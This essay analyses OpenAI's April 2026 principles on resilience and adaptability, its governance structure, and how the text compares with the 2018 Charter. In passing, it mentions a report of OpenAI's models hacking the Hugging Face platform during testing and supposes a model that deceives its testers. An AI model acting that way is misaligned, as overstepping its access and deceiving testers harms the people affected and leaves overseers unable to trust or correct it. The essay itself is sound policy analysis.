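# How OpenAI's April 2026 principles treat safety through resilience and adaptability

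## OpenAI's April 2026 principles and the terms they use

*Our principles* is a short statement of the aims and strategy of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI published it on 26 April 2026 under the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Much of the text concerns access to artificial intelligence (AI) and the prosperity Altman expects from it. Two of its five principles, resilience and adaptability, address the dangers of AI. They cover how OpenAI intends to limit the harm AI could do, including harm from its own models, and how it will change course as it learns.

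Those two passages matter because OpenAI is one of a handful of companies building the most capable AI systems, and it expects the work to speed up. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company's plan of 8 June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. Altman also holds that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, so a good deal of the plan depends on governments, other companies and the public doing part of the safety work.

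The five principles, in Altman's order, are:

1. Democratization: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power over AI in a few hands, and wants democratic processes to shape the key decisions.
2. Empowerment: people should have wide freedom to use AI for their own goals, within limits that keep harm low.
3. Universal prosperity: everyone should be able to have an excellent life, which Altman thinks will take huge amounts of computing infrastructure and perhaps new economic models.
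4. Resilience: AI will bring new risks, and OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society to solve them.
5. Adaptability: OpenAI will update its positions as it learns more.

Altman gives two examples of where resilience is needed. Very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, so society needs pathogen-agnostic countermeasures, which work even when nobody knows in advance which germ is spreading. And as models get better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, defenders should use them quickly to secure open-source code and critical infrastructure. Altman adds that OpenAI must still make its own systems safe, and he expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers on serious problems before going further. Adaptability is a promise to change position as the evidence changes and to be open about when, how and why. His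 only concrete example is a future in which OpenAI gives up some empowerment for more resilience.

### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the structure the company announced on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The business is OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with ordinary shareholders that must also advance a stated mission and consider the interests of everyone with a stake in its work. At the time of the change, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

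The Foundation is a minority owner, but it controls the Group through special voting rights that let it appoint every member of the Group's board and replace any of them at any time. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, trace this power to a special share called Class N stock, and point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board. The same share carries sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define. Aguilar and Bracy, critics whose coalition has asked the US securities regulator to pause or set conditions on OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, raise the undefined phrase as a risk to investors. The missing definition matters at least as much for safety, since a decision to hold back a dangerous model would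 presumably be a "safety and security" decision.

The Foundation, a charity, formally has final authority, but its board overlaps heavily with the Group's. Under the 2025 arrangement, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sits on the Group's board, except Zico Kolter. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI committed to moving a second director into that position within a year. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and the committee. He is also a non-voting observer at the Group.

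OpenAI also faces strong commercial pressure in the other direction. Fortune (2026) put its value at $852 billion in June, just after it had filed confidentially to go public, and quoted an analyst who saw few places other than the public markets where it could raise the capital it needs.

Both the Foundation and the business cite the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Altman repeats it in *Our principles*. A month earlier, the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor (2026), opened *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* with the same words and announced that the Foundation was starting to use its new resources.

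### What the terms mean

OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, the Charter, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition is based on economic performance, so a machine doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do to qualify. It leaves open how much work counts as "most" and who measures it, and Altman uses the term in 2026 without defining it again.

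OpenAI's own use of "AGI" has also loosened. In its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a single transformative moment but had come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki were listing "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth among the company's goals, which sounds closer to a product than to a threshold. This looser usage makes any promise that depends on AGI's arrival hard to enforce, because people can disagree about whether it has arrived.

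A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, so a frontier model of one year may be ordinary the next. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) uses the term for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it thinks can create risks related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Alignment is the technical work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In the 2025 post, OpenAI describes misalignment as AI behaviour that is out of line with the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, such as undermining human control. It lists two other kinds of failure separately: misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, and societal disruption, such as growing inequality or social tension.

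The distinction helps in reading the resilience principle because Altman's two examples, an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack, are mostly cases of misuse. A model that did whatever its user wanted could still help a malicious user. Better vaccines and more secure software would protect people in that case, whatever the model does. They offer much less protection against a model that deceives its developers. Altman does say that technical alignment has to continue alongside resilience.

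Altman presents resilience as an expansion of iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each before the next. OpenAI justifies this strategy by comparing two ways AI might progress. If dangerous AI arrives in a sudden leap, today's systems teach little about it, and it is prudent to treat them with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, release makes AI safer, because each system resembles the next closely enough for real-world use to reveal what needs fixing, and people get time to adjust. Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced and credits the episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. The argument assumes that progress is continuous, so a reader who expects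 sharp jumps in capability has reason to doubt it.

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to prepare for, withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. *Our principles* doesn't define resilience, but Altman and Pachocki did six weeks later, in a footnote to their plan. They define "AI resilience" as all the people, institutions and arrangements that help a society "anticipate, withstand, adapt to, and rapidly recover from AI-driven disruptions." They compare AI with the car, which they say became broadly beneficial only because societies developed seatbelts, traffic laws, drivers' licences, crash testing and roads. They write that the aim was never to stop people from driving.

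The comparison fairly describes how societies usually make a technology safer, but it assumes there is time to respond. Americans drove for decades before their government required seatbelts in new cars, and many people died in the meantime. Road deaths happen one crash at a time, so lawmakers could watch the toll and respond to it. They might not be able to do that with a new pathogen. The comparison works best for harms that are small, frequent and visible, unlike Altman's leading example in April.

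OpenAI also uses "resilience" more broadly in some documents than in others. In its policy agenda, it puts education, job training, deepfakes and data-centre energy under AI resilience, and dangerous frontier models under safety. All of that may be worthwhile, but a school programme in AI literacy and a stockpile of protective equipment guard against very different things, and money spent on "resilience" could go to either.

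### The circumstances, and the use OpenAI has made of the text

The principles followed a controversy over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply its AI to the Pentagon, hours after the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused a contract that lacked explicit limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. Within days, Altman conceded that OpenAI's deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and was adding a ban on intentional domestic surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some users switched to Anthropic's chatbot (on the users, Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*). heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also connects the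 new text with questions raised by a boycott campaign called QuitGPT.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes the statement as probably an indirect answer to the Pentagon criticism, and as a rationale for business decisions such as OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power. Harvey (2026), in *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI's Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*, points to Altman's apology, the day before publication, to the community of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a gunman carried out a mass shooting in February. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier and banned the account, but did not tell the police.

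The timing of the principles is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI is in the news so often that it would have had few quiet weeks to choose from. Harvey more usefully concludes that the text now gives regulators and users a fixed standard for judging the company's later decisions.

Jury selection in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began in Oakland on 27 April, the day after OpenAI published its principles (Nusca, 2026, *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury*). Musk, a co-founder, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its original mission when it added a for-profit arm. He sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and the unwinding of the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).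 Because the verdict rested on the filing deadline, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

OpenAI has continued to use the principles. Its June policy agenda opens with the mission and all five principles, which OpenAI describes as shaping both how it builds AI and how it engages in public policy. The company also organizes its standing web page, *Our approach to public policy*, around the same five, shortening the third to "Prosperity". Legislators can therefore hold OpenAI's lobbyists to Altman's wording.

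Judging the document starts with what the resilience and adaptability passages commit OpenAI to do and which parts are only expectations. It also matters whether they promise more or less than the Charter, which pledged that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. The next questions concern evidence: whether releasing models in steps reduces risk, whether anyone is building the defences the plan relies on, and quickly enough, and whether governments and rival developers have cooperated with OpenAI as Altman expected. OpenAI temporarily halted work on its most capable models in August and September 2026, which raises the questions of what made it stop and what let it resume. A final question is whether OpenAI explains changes to its principles, as Altman promised.

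## What the resilience and adaptability principles commit OpenAI to

Altman wrote nine sentences under resilience and eight under adaptability. The table below lists all seventeen in order and labels each as a commitment (OpenAI will do something, or keep doing it), a forecast, a belief or an account of the past. Several sentences mix two kinds, and those that include a commitment count as commitments.

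| Principle | What Altman writes, in short | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | AI will bring new risks, and OpenAI will work with companies, governments and society to solve them | Commitment |
| | OpenAI will make "significant use" of the Foundation's resources for this | Commitment |
| | No AI lab can ensure a good future alone | Belief |
| | Very capable models may make new pathogens easier to create, so society needs pathogen-agnostic countermeasures | Forecast |
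| | As models improve at cybersecurity, "we need to" use them rapidly to secure important software, and train them to help everyone write safer code | Commitment |
| | Resilience expands iterative deployment, because society has to contend with each new level of capability | Belief |
| | Society and technology evolve together, which takes time | Belief |
| | Resilience isn't the only safety strategy, and OpenAI also needs to make safe systems and continue alignment work | Commitment |
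| | There will be periods when OpenAI needs to solve serious problems with others before going further | Forecast |
| Adaptability | Being ready to update is the only way to meet an unpredictable future | Belief |
| | OpenAI has become a larger force, and will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change | Commitment |
| | OpenAI may at times have to give up some empowerment for resilience | Forecast |
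| | AI has brought surprises and will bring more | Forecast |
| | The behaviour that emerges from AI systems will get harder to predict | Forecast |
| | OpenAI handles this by advancing carefully, deploying iteratively and learning | Commitment |
| | OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2 | Past |
| | The worry was misplaced but led to iterative deployment | Past |

The resilience and adaptability principles contain six commitments, five forecasts, four beliefs and two accounts of the past. A strict reader could count only three commitments, because only the ones on working with others, the Foundation's resources and transparency contain the words "we will". In the sentences on cybersecurity and alignment, Altman writes about what "we need" to do, and in the cybersecurity sentence "we" could mean OpenAI or everyone who runs software. The sixth, on advancing carefully, describes what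 OpenAI already does. It seems fair to include, since a company that puts its current practice into a statement of principles presumably means to keep it up.

### Five questions for each commitment

Outsiders can hold a company to a promise more easily if they know who has to act, what triggers the duty, what it requires, when it is due, and who checks that it was done. Here are the answers for the six commitments.

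| Commitment | Who acts | Trigger | What it requires | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with others on new risks | OpenAI and unnamed partners | New risks from AI | Working together "to solve them" | No date | Nobody named |
| Use the Foundation's resources | The Foundation | None; it applies already | "Significant use" | No date | Nobody named, though tax filings show total grants |
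| Use models for cyber defence | OpenAI for the training, perhaps everyone for the rest | Models' growing cyber ability | Securing open-source software and critical infrastructure | "Rapidly" | Nobody named |
| Make systems safe and continue alignment work | OpenAI | None; it applies already | Safe systems and "great work" | No date | Nobody named |
| Be transparent about changes of principle | OpenAI | A change in its operating principles | Openness about when, how and why | No date | Nobody named, though anyone can compare versions |
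| Advance carefully and deploy iteratively | OpenAI | None; it applies already | Care, gradual release and learning | No date | Nobody named |

Altman sets no deadline more specific than "rapidly" and assigns nobody to check whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. The promise of transparency is the easiest to check. It applies when OpenAI makes a change, which outsiders can see at least when OpenAI publishes it, and it has three definite parts.

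OpenAI has since taken steps that fit the vaguer promises. In September it announced a $1 billion programme for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes it as subsidized access to the company's cyber models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. This closely matches the cybersecurity sentence, although part of the money covers discounts on OpenAI's own products, so the programme may cost the company less than $1 billion. In May, OpenAI had also opened its GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, as its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains. Altman had assigned the work on pathogens to society in general, so the company did more than he had promised.

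The commitments are so loose that OpenAI could have spent $10 million on cyber defence instead of $1 billion and still have kept them. A reader can't use them to tell a serious effort from a token one, and has to judge the effort directly.

### Checking the promise about the Foundation's money

The promise to make "significant use of our Foundation's resources" is unusual among the six because spending leaves records. Altman writes "our Foundation", but the Foundation controls the company and he is only one of its directors, so its board would have to approve the money he promised.

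That board had already decided to spend it. A month before the principles appeared, Taylor had named AI resilience as one of the Foundation's main programmes and said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its work. Even earlier, the Foundation had pledged $25 billion to health research and AI resilience together. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation hadn't said how quickly it would grant the money. Altman's sentence therefore restated an existing plan and added no amount or date.

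The Foundation started from a low base, giving about $41 million to over 200 organizations in 2025, according to a tax filing described in the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the Foundation's resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to a spokesperson cited in Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). The spokesperson's figures are not broken down by programme.

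Some of the $1 billion clearly went to areas other than resilience. The Foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) covers $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. Together with the resilience grants, these come to roughly $405 million. The remaining $600 million or so could include much more for resilience, or very little.

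Whether $130 million is "significant" depends on the comparison. It is about 13% of the $1 billion in new commitments, but less than 0.1% of the Foundation's holdings, which were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply, and most of its wealth is a stake in a company that hasn't yet listed its shares. Even so, the comparison gives a sense of how much room there is to increase the funding.

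Zaremba's programme also covers more than Altman's two examples. It includes biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Taylor's list in March included all of these except cybersecurity. The Foundation added cybersecurity after Altman had used it as an example, but models were also getting better at hacking, which might explain the addition just as well.

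Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation would share the grants publicly "soon", but in late September the resilience link on its home page still led to his June essay. On the evidence so far, the Foundation has kept its promise in a loose sense, since it went from almost no grants to a substantial programme within a year, but outsiders can't yet check whether it has kept it in a stricter sense. The 2025 filing came to light in December 2026, so the 2026 filing may not appear until late 2027.

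### The passage about "proceeding further"

The most important sentence for safety is the last in the resilience passage, where Altman says he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to sufficiently solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work."

This sentence begins "We expect", so it is a forecast, though it sounds like a promise to stop. Even as a promise, it would be hard to apply. Altman sets no threshold, such as a test result or a level of capability, that would start one of these periods. He names no authority that could tell OpenAI to wait or decide when it could resume. He doesn't define "sufficiently solved", and "our work" could mean releasing a model, training one or doing any research at all.

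Suppose OpenAI's testers found that a new model gave amateurs real help in making a pathogen. One executive might call this a serious safety problem and want to hold the model back until better defences existed. Another might think that training the model to refuse such requests had solved the problem well enough, and want to release it the next week. Both could quote Altman's sentence in support. OpenAI could side with the second executive and consult no government without breaking any promise. In a binding version, OpenAI might promise to immediately stop training any model that exceeds a given score on a given test, and to resume only when a named outside body agrees. That version would answer all five questions, though OpenAI may have good reasons for not writing it.

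Altman gives the pathogen and cybersecurity examples right after claiming that no lab can ensure a good future alone, and he doesn't connect either one with holding back a model. Desmarais reads them differently, as possible illustrations of what OpenAI would do in these periods. If that were right, the forecast would at least have a rough trigger, a model that could help create a pathogen.

The sentence still has some value because employees and legislators can quote the head of a leading AI company saying in writing that the company may have to solve certain problems before going on. OpenAI's temporary halts in August and September 2026 make that forecast look reasonable, but they don't oblige the company to stop next time.

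### How the parts fit together

The two principles are best read as one argument. AI creates dangers that no lab can deal with alone, so society has to adapt to each new level of capability. Releasing models in steps is supposed to give it time to do so, because people get to know a weaker system before a stronger one arrives. If that isn't enough, OpenAI expects to hold back for a while or change its approach.

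The claim that no lab can do it alone is true if some dangers remain even when one lab does everything right. That seems to be the case, because other companies also build powerful models, and OpenAI can't repair a hospital's software on its own. But a single lab could still cause a disaster by releasing one very dangerous model, so the need for shared work doesn't reduce each developer's own responsibility.

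Relying on adaptation means assuming that defences can work and that somebody will build them. Defenders would have to gain from AI at least about as much as attackers do, or have some other advantage. If a capability favoured attackers whatever anyone did, society couldn't adapt to it, and developers would have to keep it from spreading.

Zaremba uses the history of electricity to support the claim about time. Edison's Pearl Street Station brought electric light to Manhattan in 1882, and fires and electrocutions followed in many cities. Testing laboratories, insulated wires and a national electrical code eventually made electricity safe enough for a child to use a light switch. Zaremba says this took decades, while AI resilience has to develop in years. Like OpenAI's comparison with the car, this history is stronger evidence that adaptation is slow than that society will have enough time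 to adapt to AI.

OpenAI argues that because people need time to adapt, it should release models gradually. This step relies on more assumptions than any other in the argument. Progress has to be continuous, as OpenAI assumes, and the gap after each release has to be long enough for people to respond. Any harm along the way has to be recoverable, and other developers must not move so fast that OpenAI's pace stops mattering. People also have to learn mainly from systems they can use, since otherwise the need for time would be an equally good reason to release models later. Altman supplies the premise about learning through use when he writes that society's adjustment "cannot be done in a vacuum."

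Learning this way is risky because a general release gives attackers a new capability on the same day that it alerts everyone else. OpenAI can reduce this risk by giving defenders access first, as it did for biodefence developers. This is also a gradual release, but access expands in steps as well as capability.

Adaptability is the fallback, requiring OpenAI to notice when the plan is failing and respond in time, even if responding costs it money. Altman expects the behaviour of AI systems to become increasingly difficult to predict, which would make this harder. That is a reason to take small steps and watch closely, but it also means each step may reveal less about the next.

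### Alignment, and the caution under empowerment

Although the principles focus heavily on society, Altman still treats alignment as OpenAI's own job. He writes that resilience isn't "our only safety strategy" and that alignment work has to continue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* correctly treats gradual release as one element of the approach and alignment as a separate challenge.

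Alignment seems less central to OpenAI's view of safety than it once was. Zaremba recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving it. He still calls it critical, but now only "one part of the puzzle". His programme plans to support alignment science and independent testing of models, so some "resilience" money should go to alignment too. Altman's sentence shows that OpenAI hasn't abandoned alignment, but it doesn't indicate how much staff time or computing power the company will put into it.

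Some of the caution in *Our principles* appears under empowerment rather than resilience or adaptability. There, Altman accepts a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that minimizes harm, from catastrophes down to local harms and "corrosive societal effects". He writes that OpenAI will lean towards caution while it is uncertain and relax its constraints as it gathers more evidence.

This is a real commitment, and in one respect it is stronger than anything under resilience because it sets a default. When OpenAI doesn't know whether something is safe, it should start with tighter limits and loosen them as evidence comes in, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer restrictions.

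The passage follows a promise of "very broad latitude" for users, so its "constraints" are most naturally read as rules about what people may do with OpenAI's products. Altman's phrase "build and deploy" suggests something wider, but he doesn't say that uncertainty would stop OpenAI from training a model. OpenAI would also presumably judge for itself when it had enough evidence to relax the constraints. Altman doesn't describe what would tighten them again. The closest he comes is his remark under adaptability about trading empowerment for resilience.

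### Whether the text should be this general

There is a good case for keeping a statement like this short and general. It can set a direction for years, while detailed policies contain the thresholds and change as the technology does. A pathogen test that was demanding in April might be useless by December. OpenAI has such a policy, the Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The case would be stronger if Altman had cited it. He mentions no detailed policy, so a reader can't tell which documents define "caution" or "sufficiently solved".

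The objection to most of these commitments is that nobody could show OpenAI had broken them. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course-correct* argues that principles should be "clear and emphatic" and that this version gives the company more room for manoeuvre than before. Altman invites "an enormous amount of scrutiny", but he gives critics little to measure OpenAI against. Harvey's view that the text gives regulators and users a fixed standard is fairly convincing for the promise of transparency, partly convincing for the Foundation's money, and much less convincing for the rest.

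OpenAI can make promises that people can check. In another April 2026 document, on industrial policy, it promised to support others in testing and challenging its ideas. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects and presented them as following through on that commitment. The promise was modest and not very precise, but anyone could see whether OpenAI awarded the grants.

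The need for flexibility explains why Altman left out technical thresholds, but not why he named nobody to check the commitments, since that detail wouldn't go out of date with the next model. He could have asked the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to report once a year on all six commitments without setting any thresholds.

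## How the 2026 principles differ from the 2018 Charter on safety

OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018. It is roughly 400 words long and has four headings, with two short paragraphs under each. The table below splits those paragraphs into twelve clauses and sets each beside the nearest passage in Altman's *Our principles*. "Widened" means *Our principles* covers more people or more kinds of harm than the Charter does, "weakened" means it requires less of OpenAI, and "missing" means it has no similar passage.

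| Charter heading | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | Use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all | Give everyone access to AI and share prosperity widely | Kept |
| | Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | Resist concentrated power, and minimize harm from catastrophes down to local harms | Widened |
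| | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Nothing close | Missing |
| | Minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders | Nothing close | Missing |
| Long-term safety | Do the research required to make AGI safe | Make safe systems and continue alignment work | Weakened |
| | Drive the adoption of that research across the AI community | Nothing close | Missing |
| | Stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful project that nears AGI first | Only an expectation of joint work before going further | Missing |
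| Technical leadership | Be on the "cutting edge of AI capabilities" | No such claim, though Altman defends buying huge amounts of computing power | Missing |
| | Lead in areas close to the mission before AGI arrives | Nothing close | Missing |
| Cooperative orientation | Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Work with companies, governments, international agencies and other AGI developers | Widened |
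| | Provide public goods that help society on the path to AGI | Spend the Foundation's money and help secure open-source software | Kept |
| | Share safety, policy and standards research | Openness about changes of principle only | Missing |

Altman kept two of the twelve clauses, widened two, weakened one and left out seven, though some of these classifications are debatable. In 2018 OpenAI promised to "avoid enabling" uses of AI that harm humanity. Altman also covers local harms and corrosive effects on society, but he promises only to minimize harm, which allows for some. A stricter reader could therefore call that clause weakened rather than widened.

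The table starts from the Charter's commitments, so it omits what Altman added in 2026. The Charter has no equivalent to his promise to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles, or to his default towards caution while OpenAI is uncertain.

### Research, leadership and the duty to humanity

The 2018 Charter commits OpenAI to "doing the research required to make AGI safe," so the amount of research depends on how hard the problem is. In the 2026 principles, Altman writes that OpenAI needs to "continue to do great work on technical alignment," which takes the present effort as the baseline. He also says OpenAI needs to make safe systems, which is an advantage over the Charter's wording because it covers the models people use today as well as AGI.

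In 2018 OpenAI also committed to getting the rest of the AI community to adopt safety research. Altman left this out of the 2026 principles, which is odd because he argues that no lab can ensure a good future alone, and a safety method doesn't make a rival's model safer until the rival uses it. His closest substitute is training models to help everyone write more secure software, which improves security but does little for alignment. On 30 November, OpenAI came closer to the 2018 commitment by proposing shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

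The Charter's clause on sharing research was more a forecast than a promise. OpenAI was publishing most of its research in 2018, but it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. Altman doesn't discuss publishing in the 2026 principles. OpenAI still releases some safety work, including a technical report in August on how its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, but nothing in the 2026 text would stop it from releasing less.

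The 2018 Charter argued that a group offering only policy and safety advice would have too little influence over AGI's effects on society, so OpenAI had to build systems as capable as anyone's. Altman doesn't repeat this argument in the 2026 principles, perhaps because OpenAI's position at the frontier is already well known. The Charter also said OpenAI would stop competing if a careful rival got close to AGI first. OpenAI was still competing hard in 2026, and Altman's principles included no such limit.

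Altman doesn't mention the Charter's duty to humanity, but part of it survives in OpenAI's agreements with two states. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties (legal duties to act in another's interests) to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

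Outside safety and security, the business's directors can weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) expresses regret about this and gives lobbying as an example of a decision where the two might conflict. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring. The remaining duty is narrower than the Charter's but more precise, because it specifies who owes it and which interests they must ignore.

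California also required the company to adopt conflict-of-interest policies, a legal successor to the Charter's promise to minimize such conflicts. It is less clear whether the policies work. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors in September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that buy OpenAI's products.

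### The stop-and-assist clause

Most commentators on the new principles noticed that they omit the Charter's stop-and-assist clause. In the Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." It therefore committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

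In 2018, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. Altman repeats the mission in 2026 but omits that sentence, which matters for safety when laboratories are racing. Suppose two laboratories are both about two years from AGI, and each would need six months for safety tests at the end. A laboratory that runs the tests gives the other half a year's lead, so both are tempted to cut them short. If one drops out and lends the other its staff and computers, the remaining laboratory has time for the full tests. This arrangement suits only a company that doesn't mind who builds AGI, as OpenAI said it didn't in 2018.

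The clause was hard to apply from the start. It required an estimate of a rival's chance of building AGI, which depends on secret work and on the Charter's loose definition of AGI. OpenAI would presumably make that estimate itself, and could lose much of its business by admitting that the condition was met. The Charter doesn't specify whose values count in "value-aligned", or what happens if two companies are equally close to AGI. The rival would also have to want the help, and an agreement between two competitors to stop competing would raise antitrust questions.

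Altman's forecast makes the two-year trigger less remote than it was in 2018. Not For Private Gain noted that he said in an August interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a rival with similar models probably has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. The dispute would then be over whether the rival was careful enough and whether it was ahead.

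Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, had pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter, Tech Brew reported, citing a New Yorker investigation that drew on more than 200 pages of his notes. According to the magazine, as quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the newsletter writer thezvi, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands when Microsoft was about to invest in OpenAI in 2019. Preserving the clause was first on the list, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

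That is one side's recollection, and Amodei now competes with OpenAI. Even with the provision, OpenAI could have honoured the clause, because the published Charter requires it to stop competing and to assist, and doesn't mention a merger. Stopping would not have needed Microsoft's permission, but it would be difficult to hand a rival staff, computers and unpublished methods on a large scale without something like a merger. An ordinary investment contract can therefore interfere with a promise that OpenAI made before it had such investors.

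OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a separate "AGI clause", which restricted Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. On 27 April, a day after Altman published the principles, Willison (2026) reported in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the clause had ended. Its end has no bearing on whether OpenAI would help a rival, though the two issues are easy to confuse.

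### A rival's progress or an unsolved problem

The closest counterpart in the 2026 principles to the Charter's stop-and-assist clause is Altman's expectation that there will be periods when OpenAI has to work with others to solve serious problems before going further. Both passages concern OpenAI holding back, but the Charter clause depends on how far a rival has progressed, while the 2026 sentence depends on whether a serious problem remains unsolved.

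| Situation | Under the stop-and-assist clause | Under Altman's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| A careful rival is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI | OpenAI stops competing and helps | OpenAI carries on, unless a serious problem remains unsolved |
| A careless rival is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI | OpenAI carries on | OpenAI may seek joint work on any serious problem |
| OpenAI is ahead, and its newest model deceives its testers | OpenAI carries on | OpenAI expects to solve the problem with others first |

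Altman's sentence covers the third situation, which the clause omits. This is an improvement because the leading company is most likely to meet a new danger first. OpenAI's halts in August and September were examples of this situation, since its own models prompted them.

The drawback is that Altman only forecasts what OpenAI will do, while the Charter contains a commitment. He also leaves out the reason for the Charter's stop-and-assist clause, which was meant to remove competitive pressure by having one competitor withdraw. Under that pressure, a company can find an unsolved problem, want to work on it with others, and still feel that it can't wait because a competitor is three months behind. Altman hopes for collaboration with "other AGI efforts", but he gives them no reason to slow down.

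Both passages are weakest when a rival is careless about safety. The Charter did not require OpenAI to help such a rival, and OpenAI would presumably try to beat it, which is the race it said it feared. The 2026 text would let OpenAI invite the rival to cooperate, but the rival could refuse.

### What the count of "AGI" shows

The term "AGI" appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in *Our principles*, once in the mission and once in the phrase "other AGI efforts". *Their principles*, a newsletter post by caput, uses the same count to argue that OpenAI has downgraded AGI to a footnote. *Our principles* is more than twice as long as the Charter, so the term's frequency fell even more steeply than the count.

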